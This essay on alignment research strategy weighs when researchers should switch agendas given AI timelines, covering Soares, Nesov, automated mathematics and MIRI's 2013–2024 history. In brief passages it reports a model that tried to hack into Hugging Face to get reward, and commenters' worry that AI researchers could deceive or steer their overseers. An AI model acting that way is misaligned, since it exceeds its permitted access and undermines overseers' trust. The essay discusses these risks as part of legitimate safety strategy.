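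Nobody knows T, but as long as AI is sure to take longer than the ramp-up, we can use the average time left. If there is a 50% chance of two years and a 50% chance of ten, the average is six, and with a year of ramp-up a new agenda has to be more than 1.2 times as productive as the old one to justify switching. Someone who planned only for the two-year case would require it to be twice as productive and would reject many worthwhile switches. If work does three times as much good in the two-year case, the requirement rises from 1.2 to about 1.33.

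Small errors in judging the new agenda have large effects. A researcher knows the old agenda's frustrations but has yet to discover the new one's, and so may easily overrate it. If the new agenda turns out to be 1.2 times as productive instead of 1.5, the minimum time left for a switch to be worthwhile rises from three years to six. The ramp-up times here are guesses too, and studies of scientists who changed fields are a better guide to the time lost by switching.

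### Where the rule fails

Many agendas don't produce value steadily. A proof with a missing step or a half-built monitoring tool may be worth nothing until somebody completes it. Suppose a researcher has three years left before the deadline and has finished four years of a five-year agenda, which will be worth five units when complete and nothing before then. A new agenda would take a year to learn and then produce two units a year. Switching immediately leaves two productive years, worth four units. Staying for one more year yields the old agenda's five units and leaves time to learn the new one and work on it for a year, for a total of seven. The old agenda's average of one unit a year understates the value of its last year, because all five units depend on finishing it.

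The need to finish an agenda can equally be a reason to leave it. If an agenda has value only when complete and is certain to miss the deadline, such as a ten-year theory with four years left, its v_old is zero unless somebody else can finish it sooner. Under the rule, researchers should then switch whenever the time left is longer than the ramp-up, as long as the new agenda can produce something in the time that remains after it.

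A short timeline gives researchers more reason to stay with an agenda that can still produce results before the deadline, and more reason to leave one that cannot.

An agenda can also be worth nothing because it has failed a fair test or because new systems have made its question irrelevant. Leaving it then loses only ramp-up time, and the time already spent is no reason to stay. But it is hard to know when this has happened. A researcher who thinks there is an even chance that the old agenda is worthless should halve its expected productivity. If a new agenda would otherwise be 1.5 times as productive, this cuts the minimum time left for a switch to be worthwhile from three years to one and a half. A good test of whether the old agenda works could therefore be more useful than a better estimate of when AI will arrive.

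### Why alignment researchers do not "stack"

The three researchers who rotated among agendas kept them going because each could take over from another. Soares doubts that leading alignment researchers can do this. In 2023 he argued that they do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. He said that people with enough vision to lead research nearly always start in a new direction. His examples include Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, whose research programmes he thinks do not speed each other up.

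Soares's explanation is that there are many possible approaches and people cannot make progress without an intuition to guide them. Few people have an intuition that might lead to a solution, and those who do rarely have the same one. Assistants and a like-minded colleague or two might double a leader's speed. He says he tried several ways to get people to lead research in the same direction, and failed. This worries him, though he does not think anyone is doing something wrong, because he believes new fields often develop this way. If every leader's approach would take 30 years to succeed, the first solution arrives 30 years after the first leader began, no matter how many others join.

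If Soares is right, pivots by leading researchers are especially harmful to the field. A programme that only one person can lead stops when that person leaves, even if it still has money and staff. A pivot by someone running one of many similar experiments harms the field much less, since someone else can probably take over the experiment.

Several people replied to Soares that a variety of approaches is an advantage, because some will take much less than 30 years and only one has to work. The mathematics supports this if success is mostly a matter of luck. Suppose each approach has the same small chance of succeeding in any year and takes 30 years on average. If ten people work on ten independent approaches, the first success takes three years on average, the same as if they had divided one 30-year project perfectly among themselves.

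But if every approach takes at least 20 years plus a random wait that averages ten years, the expected time to the first success is 30 years with one person, 21 with ten and about 20 with a hundred. Extra people shorten only the random wait. Soares accepts that different paths have different lengths and that more people help somewhat, but he doubts that they help in proportion to their number.

Pivots also have very different effects in the two cases. If the chance of success is the same every year, a researcher is no closer to success after ten years on an approach than on the first day, and loses only the ramp-up time by switching. If success takes at least 20 years, someone who switches after 15 has to start the whole period again. Experiments on existing models are probably closer to the first case, since a surprising result can turn up in a few months, and agent foundations is probably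 closer to the second. In both cases, variety helps much more when many people work on different approaches at the same time than when one person tries them in turn.

Abandoned work may still help later researchers. One reply to Soares was that every published attempt, even a failed one, helps newcomers understand the problem better and waste less time on their own first steps. In another reply, a commenter blamed the lack of cumulative work partly on the culture of the forums where alignment researchers publish, arguing that it rewards people for reinventing ideas in their own terms, whereas academic journals make authors build on earlier work. If that is part of the cause, researchers could build on earlier work more than they do now, and less would be lost when they change agendas.

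### How parallel is alignment research?

Long before Soares built his model, Yudkowsky (2013) suggested in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* that the most likely reason for failing to build friendly AI (FAI) was the amount of research that has to happen in sequence. By friendly AI he meant AI with good goals that it would keep while improving itself. He expected this research to be mathematical and to depend on insights, but thought developers could assemble an unsafe AI from many separate pieces. More people and computing power would therefore help unsafe AI more than friendly AI, so he concluded that slower economic growth was probably good news.

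In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Christiano listed five claims that this argument needed, including that serial depth is what makes safety theory harder than building unsafe AI. He did not see how anyone could give any of them more than a 50% chance, and put the chance that all five were true below 1%. He compared the argument to saying that adding people to a dam project would make them less likely to understand the dam by the time it was finished, because one of them would stumble on a makeshift way to build it. Yudkowsky replied that almost anything looks improbable when broken into enough steps. He gave odds of between two to one and four to one that safety depends on insights that parallelise badly compared with unsafe AI. He admitted this was the main weak point in his case, but thought the opposite claim was weaker.

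Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had measurements, so their odds show little more than how much they disagreed. But the case against restarts rests on a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. Christiano doubted that safety research is less parallel than research on unsafe AI, but even if the two are equally parallel, a researcher who abandons a long chain of dependent steps has to start another from the beginning.

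Katja Grace accepted that serial work matters but drew the opposite conclusion about growth. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, she argued that if the economy grows and the population does not, each researcher gets more done in a working life. One person can then take a line of research further before a newcomer replaces them and has to learn it from the start. A pivot causes the same kind of loss, because someone who does not understand the work replaces someone who does. Anything that makes individual researchers more productive helps serial work, even if adding researchers does not.

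A common objection to Soares is that all his examples come from mathematics and theoretical science. A commenter on his note argued that engineering is usually much more parallel, citing how quickly technology advances in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody has invented a framework, many engineers could work to implement and improve it.

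That reply is convincing only if alignment needs such a framework. Another commenter thought that a collection of methods without a rigorous theory might be enough to align AI systems of roughly human ability, which could then help align the next ones. On this view, most of the work is already parallel. Research on emergent misalignment has grown rapidly, which at least shows that many people can contribute to an experimental agenda at once.

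People may also not recognise serial work until they have done it. The commenter who raised the wartime example argued that much of the work that turned out to be a serial bottleneck had looked parallel beforehand. Prioritising serial work also assumes that enough people will do the parallel work in time. In Soares's model, finishing only the four long chunks in 26 years is as much of a failure as finishing only the short ones in 24.

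This uncertainty weakens the case for moving everyone into theory, but it also makes pivots riskier, because a researcher may wrongly assume that anybody could resume the work later. Before leaving, the researcher can check by asking a competent newcomer to continue from the written record for a month. If the newcomer makes progress, the agenda can probably survive the pivot.

The most general treatment of the problem is an economics paper, Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell notes that a factory with twice the workers and machines can make twice as many goods, but two research teams that discover the same thing have produced only one idea. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Trammell finds it implausible that doubling the number of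 researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are, as standard economic models assume. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, identifies two limits on parallel work in AI research. Some computations in an experiment or training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but do not shorten each one. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work. Better tools, which he calls "parallelization technology", can raise these limits. One example would be a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes to a factory at once.

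This counts against treating engineering as fully parallel. But Trammell also believes that a shortage of researchers and other resources has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up the work. If the same is true of alignment, which is still a small field, hiring would speed it up considerably and Soares's limit would matter only later. In his own model, new people bring the finishing date forward until there are 40 of them.

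Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how quickly these limits rise. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed period. A similar experiment on an alignment problem would test Soares's claim about stacking more directly than examples from the history of physics. However, a problem defined well enough for the experiment would probably be one of the easier ones to work on in parallel.

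Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that alignment research will need human judgement for longer than it needs human labour. Africa says that AI is rapidly taking over the technical execution, and that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. Africa does not expect that to change within 18 months. Framing questions and choosing directions are close to what Soares calls serial work, so a large supply of AI labour could finish the parallel work quickly while the longest chain of serial work still took almost as long as before.

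AI systems that do research would also lose less time when they switch agendas. Trammell notes that new copies of a system can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs, without years of education. If ramp-up took a week, switching to an agenda only 1.05 times as productive would increase total output if more than 21 weeks remained. For a person who needed a year to learn the new agenda, the threshold would be 21 years. Frequent switching would then make sense for work that produces useful results steadily, but an agenda that is useful only when complete would still have to go through its steps in order.

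## Starting research that AI systems would have to finish

Ord's formula gives no value to a project that misses its deadline. This may undervalue such projects if AI systems can soon do research themselves, because they could continue the work people leave unfinished. OpenAI announced a plan to automate alignment research in 2023, and in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov explained what such automation would mean for slow agendas.

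Nesov starts from the possibility that AI systems will begin doing alignment research, alone or as assistants, while there is still time for it to help. People would then have to tell those systems what to work on, and could only assign them lines of research that somebody had already made reasonably clear. The better people understand an agenda, the better they can direct AI research on it and judge whether it deserves the effort. Partial progress today therefore has some value even on an agenda that would take humans decades to finish. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

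Nesov applies this argument mainly to agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability and AI control may be useful in the short term anyway. Unlike Ord's case for slow work, Nesov's doesn't depend on a fair chance that AI arrives late, so even someone certain that AI will take over research in three years could accept it.

### How much value survives

Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, of the French Center for AI Safety, replied to Nesov that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better for a future AI researcher than nothing, but said that writing it takes time away from work on existing systems or on policy. He also doubted that agent foundations is heading in the right direction, and if it isn't, handing it to AI could entrench bad ideas. He suspected motivated reasoning too,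 because people who have worked on theory for years would welcome a reason to continue.

The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show that the argument is wrong, and Ségerie did not explain how he arrived at a factor of ten. His estimate is still useful for seeing how much is at stake. Let P be the probability that AI arrives after a project's payoff time, and h the share of the project's value that survives if AI arrives first. The project then keeps this share of its naive value:

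**P + h × (1 − P)**

Ord's formula sets h to zero, and Ségerie's estimate corresponds roughly to h = 0.1. Under Kokotajlo's March forecast, a five-year project has to be 2.2 times as good as a quick one if h is zero, 2.0 times if h is 0.1, and 1.4 times if h is 0.5. A slower project with only a 20% chance of being in time has to be 5, 3.6 or 1.7 times as good for the same values of h. Nesov's argument therefore matters most for the slowest agendas, and makes a large difference only if h is well above Ségerie's figure.

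Estimating h is difficult because h should include only the difference the human groundwork makes. The groundwork adds nothing if AI systems would have framed the same questions equally well by themselves, or if they cannot finish the agenda even with its help. The argument works best for a period in which AI can carry out research but cannot yet choose or frame it well. That period could be short, although David Manheim, another commenter, noted that superintelligence may still be a long way off when the first roughly human-level systems arrive.

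### Who would assign the AI labour

Jurkovic replied to Nesov that AI agents will work on an agenda only if somebody assigns them to it. That could be the leaders of an AI company, or agents they have delegated the choice to. If whoever makes the choice doesn't respect the agenda, the work on it "will likely have been for nothing". Jurkovic therefore advised researchers to build credibility and agree on a theory of change that others find convincing. They should also prepare to supervise AI agents, since companies may want human experts for this for a time and will tend to hire people with recognisable credentials.

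Jurkovic also advised postponing engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easier. Suppose a tool would take a team 12 months to build now, but agents available in eight months could build it in two. A team that waits will have the tool two months sooner and eight months free for other work. If the agents arrive six months late, the team will have the tool four months later than if it had started immediately. Jurkovic acknowledged a tension, because engineering-heavy results may be especially persuasive to company leaders.

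Waiting for AI is a mistake when the slow part of the research is something AI cannot speed up. One commenter gave the example of research on ageing, which depends on observing people for decades. The more observations exist when capable AI arrives, the more it can do with them.

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, thought Jurkovic had the wrong decision-makers in mind. He argued that no company stays ahead for long, and that as long as one of the leading developers keeps selling access, outsiders can use nearly the best models for whatever they like. He thought researchers should learn to use AI systems productively for research instead of courting company leaders. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies hold the computing power and will keep more of it for themselves once AI can speed up their own research, so outsiders may finish too late to matter. Wentworth doubted that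 alignment research would be short of computing power. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models, or sell them only to large, vetted customers, if the models became too useful for cyberattacks. If progress accelerated enough, being 90 days behind could mean working with a far weaker model.

Events in October 2026 gave each side some support. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced hundreds of new results from a model that outsiders could not use, and said only that the company was working to release it responsibly. But the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. For theoretical work, then, the obstacle was access to the model rather than the cost of running it, though cost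 would be an obstacle for experiments that train large models.

### Whether anyone could trust the results

Several people who replied to Nesov asked why anyone should trust the AI that takes over the agenda. One commenter, Haiku, said that it would be misaligned, that AI was becoming harder to correct as it grew more powerful, and that safety research could not outpace capabilities research from an equal start. Kabir Kumar thought Nesov was assuming that an AI capable of so much research would have little agency. Someone replied that current systems had little agency. That claim was easier to believe in April 2025 than it is now, after Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) referred to a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get reward.

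How much this matters depends on how easily people can check the work. A computer can verify each step of a proof written in the language Lean, so the proof is just as good if an untrustworthy system wrote it. An essay about which concept of agency to adopt is far harder to check, and a system with its own aims could steer the reader. A commenter called Mis-Understandings concluded that the most useful things to produce before handing over an agenda are a way to verify the approach and evidence about whether it can work at all. The same commenter would leave questions that are hard to explain or judge to humans, since AI systems doing the research may not act in good faith. Manheim thought AI could still help with those questions, but that people should hold its work to a higher standard.

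Christiano expects problems even without bad faith. He writes that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, and that people may not understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to rely on them. He concludes that people should do slow theoretical work now because AI may not be able to do it later. Nesov recommends starting research for nearly the opposite reason, that AI may be able to finish it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano leads, is preparing for both possibilities and hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as it can.

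### If no quick approach can work

Another argument for slow research does not depend on AI systems finishing the work. Suppose a researcher is convinced that AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon, and that nothing anyone could finish in the near term would make this less likely. A slow project is then the better choice however short the researcher's timelines are, because it could still help if AI takes longer than expected. The same reasoning favours recruiting people and building up the field.

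The logic is sound, but the premise is very strong. Benson-Tilsen comes close to it when he says that nobody will solve alignment well enough within five years. *Gearing up for long timelines in a hard world* explains one researcher's choice to work on the case where alignment is hard and timelines are long. It assumes the difficulty and also cites personal fit. Christiano is less pessimistic about current methods and gives a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

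A 25% chance that quick work is useless strengthens the case for slow work much less than certainty would, because a quick project keeps 75% of its expected value. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, a five-year project would then have to be about 1.7 times as good as the quick one (0.75 ÷ 0.45), down from 2.2. On Ord's, it would only have to be 0.94 times as good, down from 1.25. Even these figures favor slow work too much, because Christiano thinks existing methods would still give researchers more time if they eventually failed. He expects months or years, not decades, which would help somewhat if a slow project were already under way.

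It is also hard to be confident that every quick approach will fail, because the field is small and researchers have barely tried many of these approaches.

### Evidence from mathematics

Nesov wrote before AI systems could finish much research of any kind. Mathematics has since provided a large test of whether they can take over problems that people have stated but not solved.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, so it made some progress on about 9% of the problems it tried and fully solved about 6%. Complete Lean proofs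 accompanied 42% of the results. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

An agenda of clearly stated problems can therefore progress very quickly once a capable model arrives, though stating the problems clearly doesn't guarantee this. Nesov's argument also depends on how much the model gained from earlier human work on each problem, and this seems to have varied.

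One of the results is a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who spent much of her career working towards a proof. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and its central construction was new to her, "some alien craziness" unlike the codes used before. She still thinks there may be a more natural proof. The model's proof clearly depended on Khot's question, but it is less clear how much it depended on the years of partial progress.

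Another result concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They could not settle the question for fractions because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions using the right kind of formula. The model's proof does not need such a definition.

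Earlier work helped more directly with a result on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out. Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took much more computing power.

Three results are too few to say how often human groundwork matters, and in each case the model had presumably learned from a vast mathematical literature. Still, these results suggest that a precise question is the part of an unfinished agenda most likely to be useful to AI. A partial solution may go unused if the AI takes a different approach.

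### Agendas that lack a clear question

Aaronson writes that everyone who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems" is now in the same position as Moshkovitz. Agent foundations mostly lacks such problems because its researchers are still looking for the definitions of goals and agency needed to state them.

Even in mathematics, someone has to work out what a problem means first. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom collected on a website the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some were ambiguous, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each, though he at least had Erdős's wording to start from.

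Computer-checked proofs do not remove this difficulty. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. This is easy for the zeta function, because the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's mathematical library. But there is no accepted definition of an agent that willingly lets people correct it, so an AI system could prove many theorems about a poor definition without making anyone safer.

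Sébastien Bubeck, who works on AI for mathematics at OpenAI, described a related weakness to The Washington Post (2026) in June. He said he tries to solve a problem as part of a wider programme, whereas "these models don't have broader agendas". Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, told the newspaper that mathematicians may put more emphasis on setting directions and creating definitions. Both comments fit Africa's view that framing questions will need human judgement for longer than technical work will. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, goes further, saying OpenAI disclosed too little for anyone to tell whether the ability extends beyond mathematics. The system might have succeeded because it was trained on problems whose answers a computer can check.

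Still, AI that only solves clearly stated problems could speed up the search for the right question. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 78 were counterexamples, the kind of result that shows a definition is wrong. If a model can find one in an afternoon instead of a year, a researcher can work through many more definitions before the deadline. The researcher would still have to work through them in sequence, but each would take less time.

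This would make it more valuable to have people who already know which definitions are worth trying. It is a weaker reason to start an agenda today just to leave behind a half-finished proof.

### AI research on an alignment problem

AI systems have also made progress on alignment problems that have a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their results. A separate program scored the trained models on several tests and rejected any method that made a model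 significantly less capable.

The best method for each failure also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the winning method was the best of roughly 150.

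In a test that bears directly on Nesov's argument, Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs, each from one human idea, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. If the same were true of whole agendas, h would be close to zero and there would be little point in starting work for AI to finish.

But an idea developed in a few hours is a poor proxy for years of work on an agenda. Both sets of agents also read the same literature, most of it presumably by human researchers, and worked towards tests that people had chosen. As with the mathematics, the most important human contribution was probably a clear problem and a way to recognise a solution. Chen and colleagues say they chose these failures partly because good tests for them exist. They contrast these failures with problems such as getting a model to reveal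 what it knows, where human judges could miss an automated researcher's errors. Many slow agendas are more like the latter.

### Leaving an agenda that somebody can resume

Nesov's argument weakens one reason to leave a slow agenda, the belief that work on it is worthless unless people finish in time. It also implies that less is lost when a researcher leaves, provided they write down enough for a person or an AI system to continue. If only one person can lead an agenda, a good record may mean that their departure delays the work instead of ending it.

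In Chen and colleagues' study, an agent began each attempt in a fresh session with no memory of the last, and continued from a file listing what it had tried and how well each method had scored. Before training a model, it also had to write a short paper explaining its reasons and method in enough detail for a person to follow. It could not change the paper after seeing the result, which made it harder to invent a justification afterwards.

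A researcher leaving a theoretical agenda has more to explain. The written record should state the question as precisely as possible, list the definitions already tried, and describe the case in which each one failed. It should also explain what would count as an answer, how to check it, and what finding would show that the approach is wrong. If a researcher is two years into a theory expected to take ten, and has four years left to work on it, spending a few months on this record may be more useful than producing another partial result.

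The record should also include why the founder left the agenda. If Jurkovic is right that AI labour will go to agendas with credibility, people deciding where to send it may assume that an abandoned agenda failed, even if its founder left only because time was short.

Before the researcher leaves, a current AI agent can test such a record more cheaply than a newcomer could. In Chen and colleagues' study, running an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. If the agent repeats a mistake the researcher already made, the notes probably have a gap. If it makes no progress, the notes may be unclear or the problem may be too hard for current models, and having a newcomer try would help show which.

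## MIRI, 2013–2024: from mathematical theory to public advocacy

MIRI took up agent foundations in 2013 and was the main organization working on it for eleven years. It moved its main effort to other work in 2017 and parted with its agent foundations team in 2024. MIRI published reasons for each decision, so readers can check how far shorter timelines explain what happened to the agenda.

MIRI had already changed course before 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. By its own account, it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in rationality and existential risk.

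### The turn to mathematics

In April 2013, MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of friendly AI (MIRI, 2013). Some problems, such as what it would mean to extrapolate human values, were so confusing that nobody could state them precisely. MIRI hoped to turn these into mathematics eventually, and meanwhile to work on problems that people could already state precisely.

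One of these was the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI system will rewrite itself only if it can prove that the new version will behave well. The new version will act on whatever it proves, so the old version has to prove that whatever the new version proves is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, limits when it can do this. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. So a consistent system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, or that everything proved by a successor that reasons in the same way is true. It can prove this about a successor with a weaker logic, but then the system loses some reasoning power with every rewrite.

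MIRI made the change mostly to work where it could be useful. Groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do outreach with a prestige that MIRI could not match. A clearly stated problem would also attract mathematicians whether or not they cared about AI, and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft within hours. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, added that nobody else was going to do the technical work. He was speaking at an October 2013 meeting between MIRI and some of its critics, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

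Shorter timelines are not among these reasons. At the same meeting, Yudkowsky talked about an AGI project 30 years away, and in *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser described the change as a goal that was already about a decade old. The change was nearly the opposite of what Ord advised a year later for such a distant deadline, although he made an exception for research that makes the subject respectable to academics, which is close to one of MIRI's reasons.

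In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser judged the new focus "tested and validated" and ready to scale up. He cited progress at MIRI's workshops and requests to see a technical agenda. That was good evidence of interest in the work, but weaker evidence that it would make AI safer.

### What agent foundations asked

Standard theories of decision-making treat an agent as something like a chess player, who sits outside the board and affects it only by making moves. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it is trying to predict, and what it does can change its own workings. MIRI's agenda, published in 2014, came to centre on this situation, which its researchers call embedded agency. Three years later, in a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) gave the researcher Scott Garrabrant's division of the subject into four problems:

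- Decision theory: what does it mean to ask what would happen if an agent did something else, when the agent is itself part of the world in question?
- World models: how can an agent model a world that is bigger than the agent and contains it?
- Robust delegation: when can an agent, or a person, trust a successor or an AI system to act for them? The Löbian obstacle belongs here.
- Subsystem alignment: how can a designer stop the parts of a system from pursuing goals of their own?

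The best-known result is logical induction, from 2016, which concerns reasoning with limited time to think. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, which doesn't help someone who has not found the proof. A sensible person who cannot compute the billionth decimal digit of some number would give a 10% probability that it is a 7.

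A logical inductor treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and uses the share's price as the statement's probability. The prices are good enough if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the prices did not reflect a pattern that such a trader could spot, the trader could profit from it forever. MIRI's researchers proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, although theirs is far too slow to use. The proof shows that it is possible in principle to learn patterns in mathematics before proving them.

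Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, said he was excited that somebody could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier, rather than by the algorithm itself. He called this "deconfusion" and compared it to the work that let people think clearly about infinity, which had baffled the best mathematicians of 1700. He also expected deconfusion to be serial, because some confusions cannot clear up until others have. He later built this idea into his model with the 25-year chunks. The drawback of deconfusion as a goal is that outsiders have trouble telling whether it is happening. Soares admitted that the evidence for it was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations.

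### Shorter timelines in 2017

In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the institute rated its own progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), according to the largest result in each area:

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning under logical uncertainty | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a more capable successor | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating designers' errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
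| Specifying values | 1 | 2 | 1 |

By MIRI's standards, the agenda was doing well in the area that produced logical induction and badly in the two areas closest to building a safe system. The forecasts for 2017 were lower partly because Soares expected some problems to be harder, and partly because MIRI planned to have its researchers explore some new directions and keep the results private at first.

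MIRI gave shorter timelines as one reason for this. Its senior staff had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive early, citing the money and talent flowing into AI and the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which had beaten top players without any large conceptual advance. On average, researchers gave only a "moderately higher" probability to AGI before 2035, and still thought there was a medium-to-high chance that it would not arrive by then. MIRI said this changed which research was likely to produce useful results in time, and made it more likely that AGI would resemble existing machine learning. It also said it had already been moving in this direction for other reasons, and in 2016, for example, had put half its team on a new agenda about advanced machine learning.

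Funding was also a factor. Since 2015, MIRI had wanted to run several programmes at once, and by the end of 2017 it could afford to. That year's fundraiser brought in $2.5 million, and it planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers.

MIRI's response to urgency was unusual because its new research directions were not quick work. Soares described them as blue-sky research that most outsiders would consider to have no practical interest. Their advantage was that more people could work on them in parallel. MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a rare kind of mathematician, but good engineers could contribute to the new work. Looking for foundations that more people can help build is reasonable if timelines are shortening and the problem still needs new foundations.

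### The unpublished directions

Only the general themes of this research are public. Companies train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's many numerical settings to reduce its errors. The method works on many kinds of problem, but nobody designs the resulting network, and it is hard to understand. MIRI wanted an alternative that would apply as broadly and produce systems that people could understand and align from the start. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and to run software experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet tried. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had started a forerunner of the work about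 three years earlier.

Soares gave several reasons for secrecy. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas takes time. Some insights might also help people build dangerous AI sooner, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this. He expected secrecy to substantially hurt hiring, fundraising and feedback, but thought research would go faster overall. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, later came to the opposite view. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that secret research lacks the feedback public research gets, and that this seems to slow it down significantly.

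In November 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In December 2019, when MIRI was about to reach 20 research staff, it was still excited about its research directions but disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Over the project's nearly four years, MIRI's annual spending had risen from $1.9 million to over $7.4 million.

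Lack of progress was the main reason for the decision. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He also wrote that the work was too slow "given our sense of how far off AGI may be", and that a field with a deadline does better to give up slow projects and pivot. MIRI did not report a new change in its timelines, but the deadline determined what counted as too slow. Without one, the same results might have justified several more years of work, since many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and a few staff kept trying to rescue it.

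MIRI had no better agenda to move to. It described itself as regrouping, and thought poorly of most alternatives elsewhere in the field. It had to compare a poor prospect with whatever a search might turn up, whereas a pivot normally depends on comparing two agendas. Outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was right. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI had long-term models of which early achievements would indicate progress, but MIRI did not publish those models, so outsiders cannot check whether the work failed a test that its researchers had set in advance. For the same reason, they could not take the work over.

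Work on agent foundations continued alongside this. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a framework that treats the boundary between an agent and its environment as one of many ways to divide up a situation, rather than as a given, as older models do. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses an agent can consider, as is usually the case for an agent smaller than its world.

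### The turn to policy and communications

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, and kept its agent foundations team at the same size. In October 2023 it announced that technical research was no longer its top priority, and in January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change. MIRI now mainly aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and planned to build support for it through public communication.

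Bourgon gave two reasons: MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope of persuading people. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium had been the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and senators had discussed the probability of doom at a forum Bourgon attended. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated both reasons.

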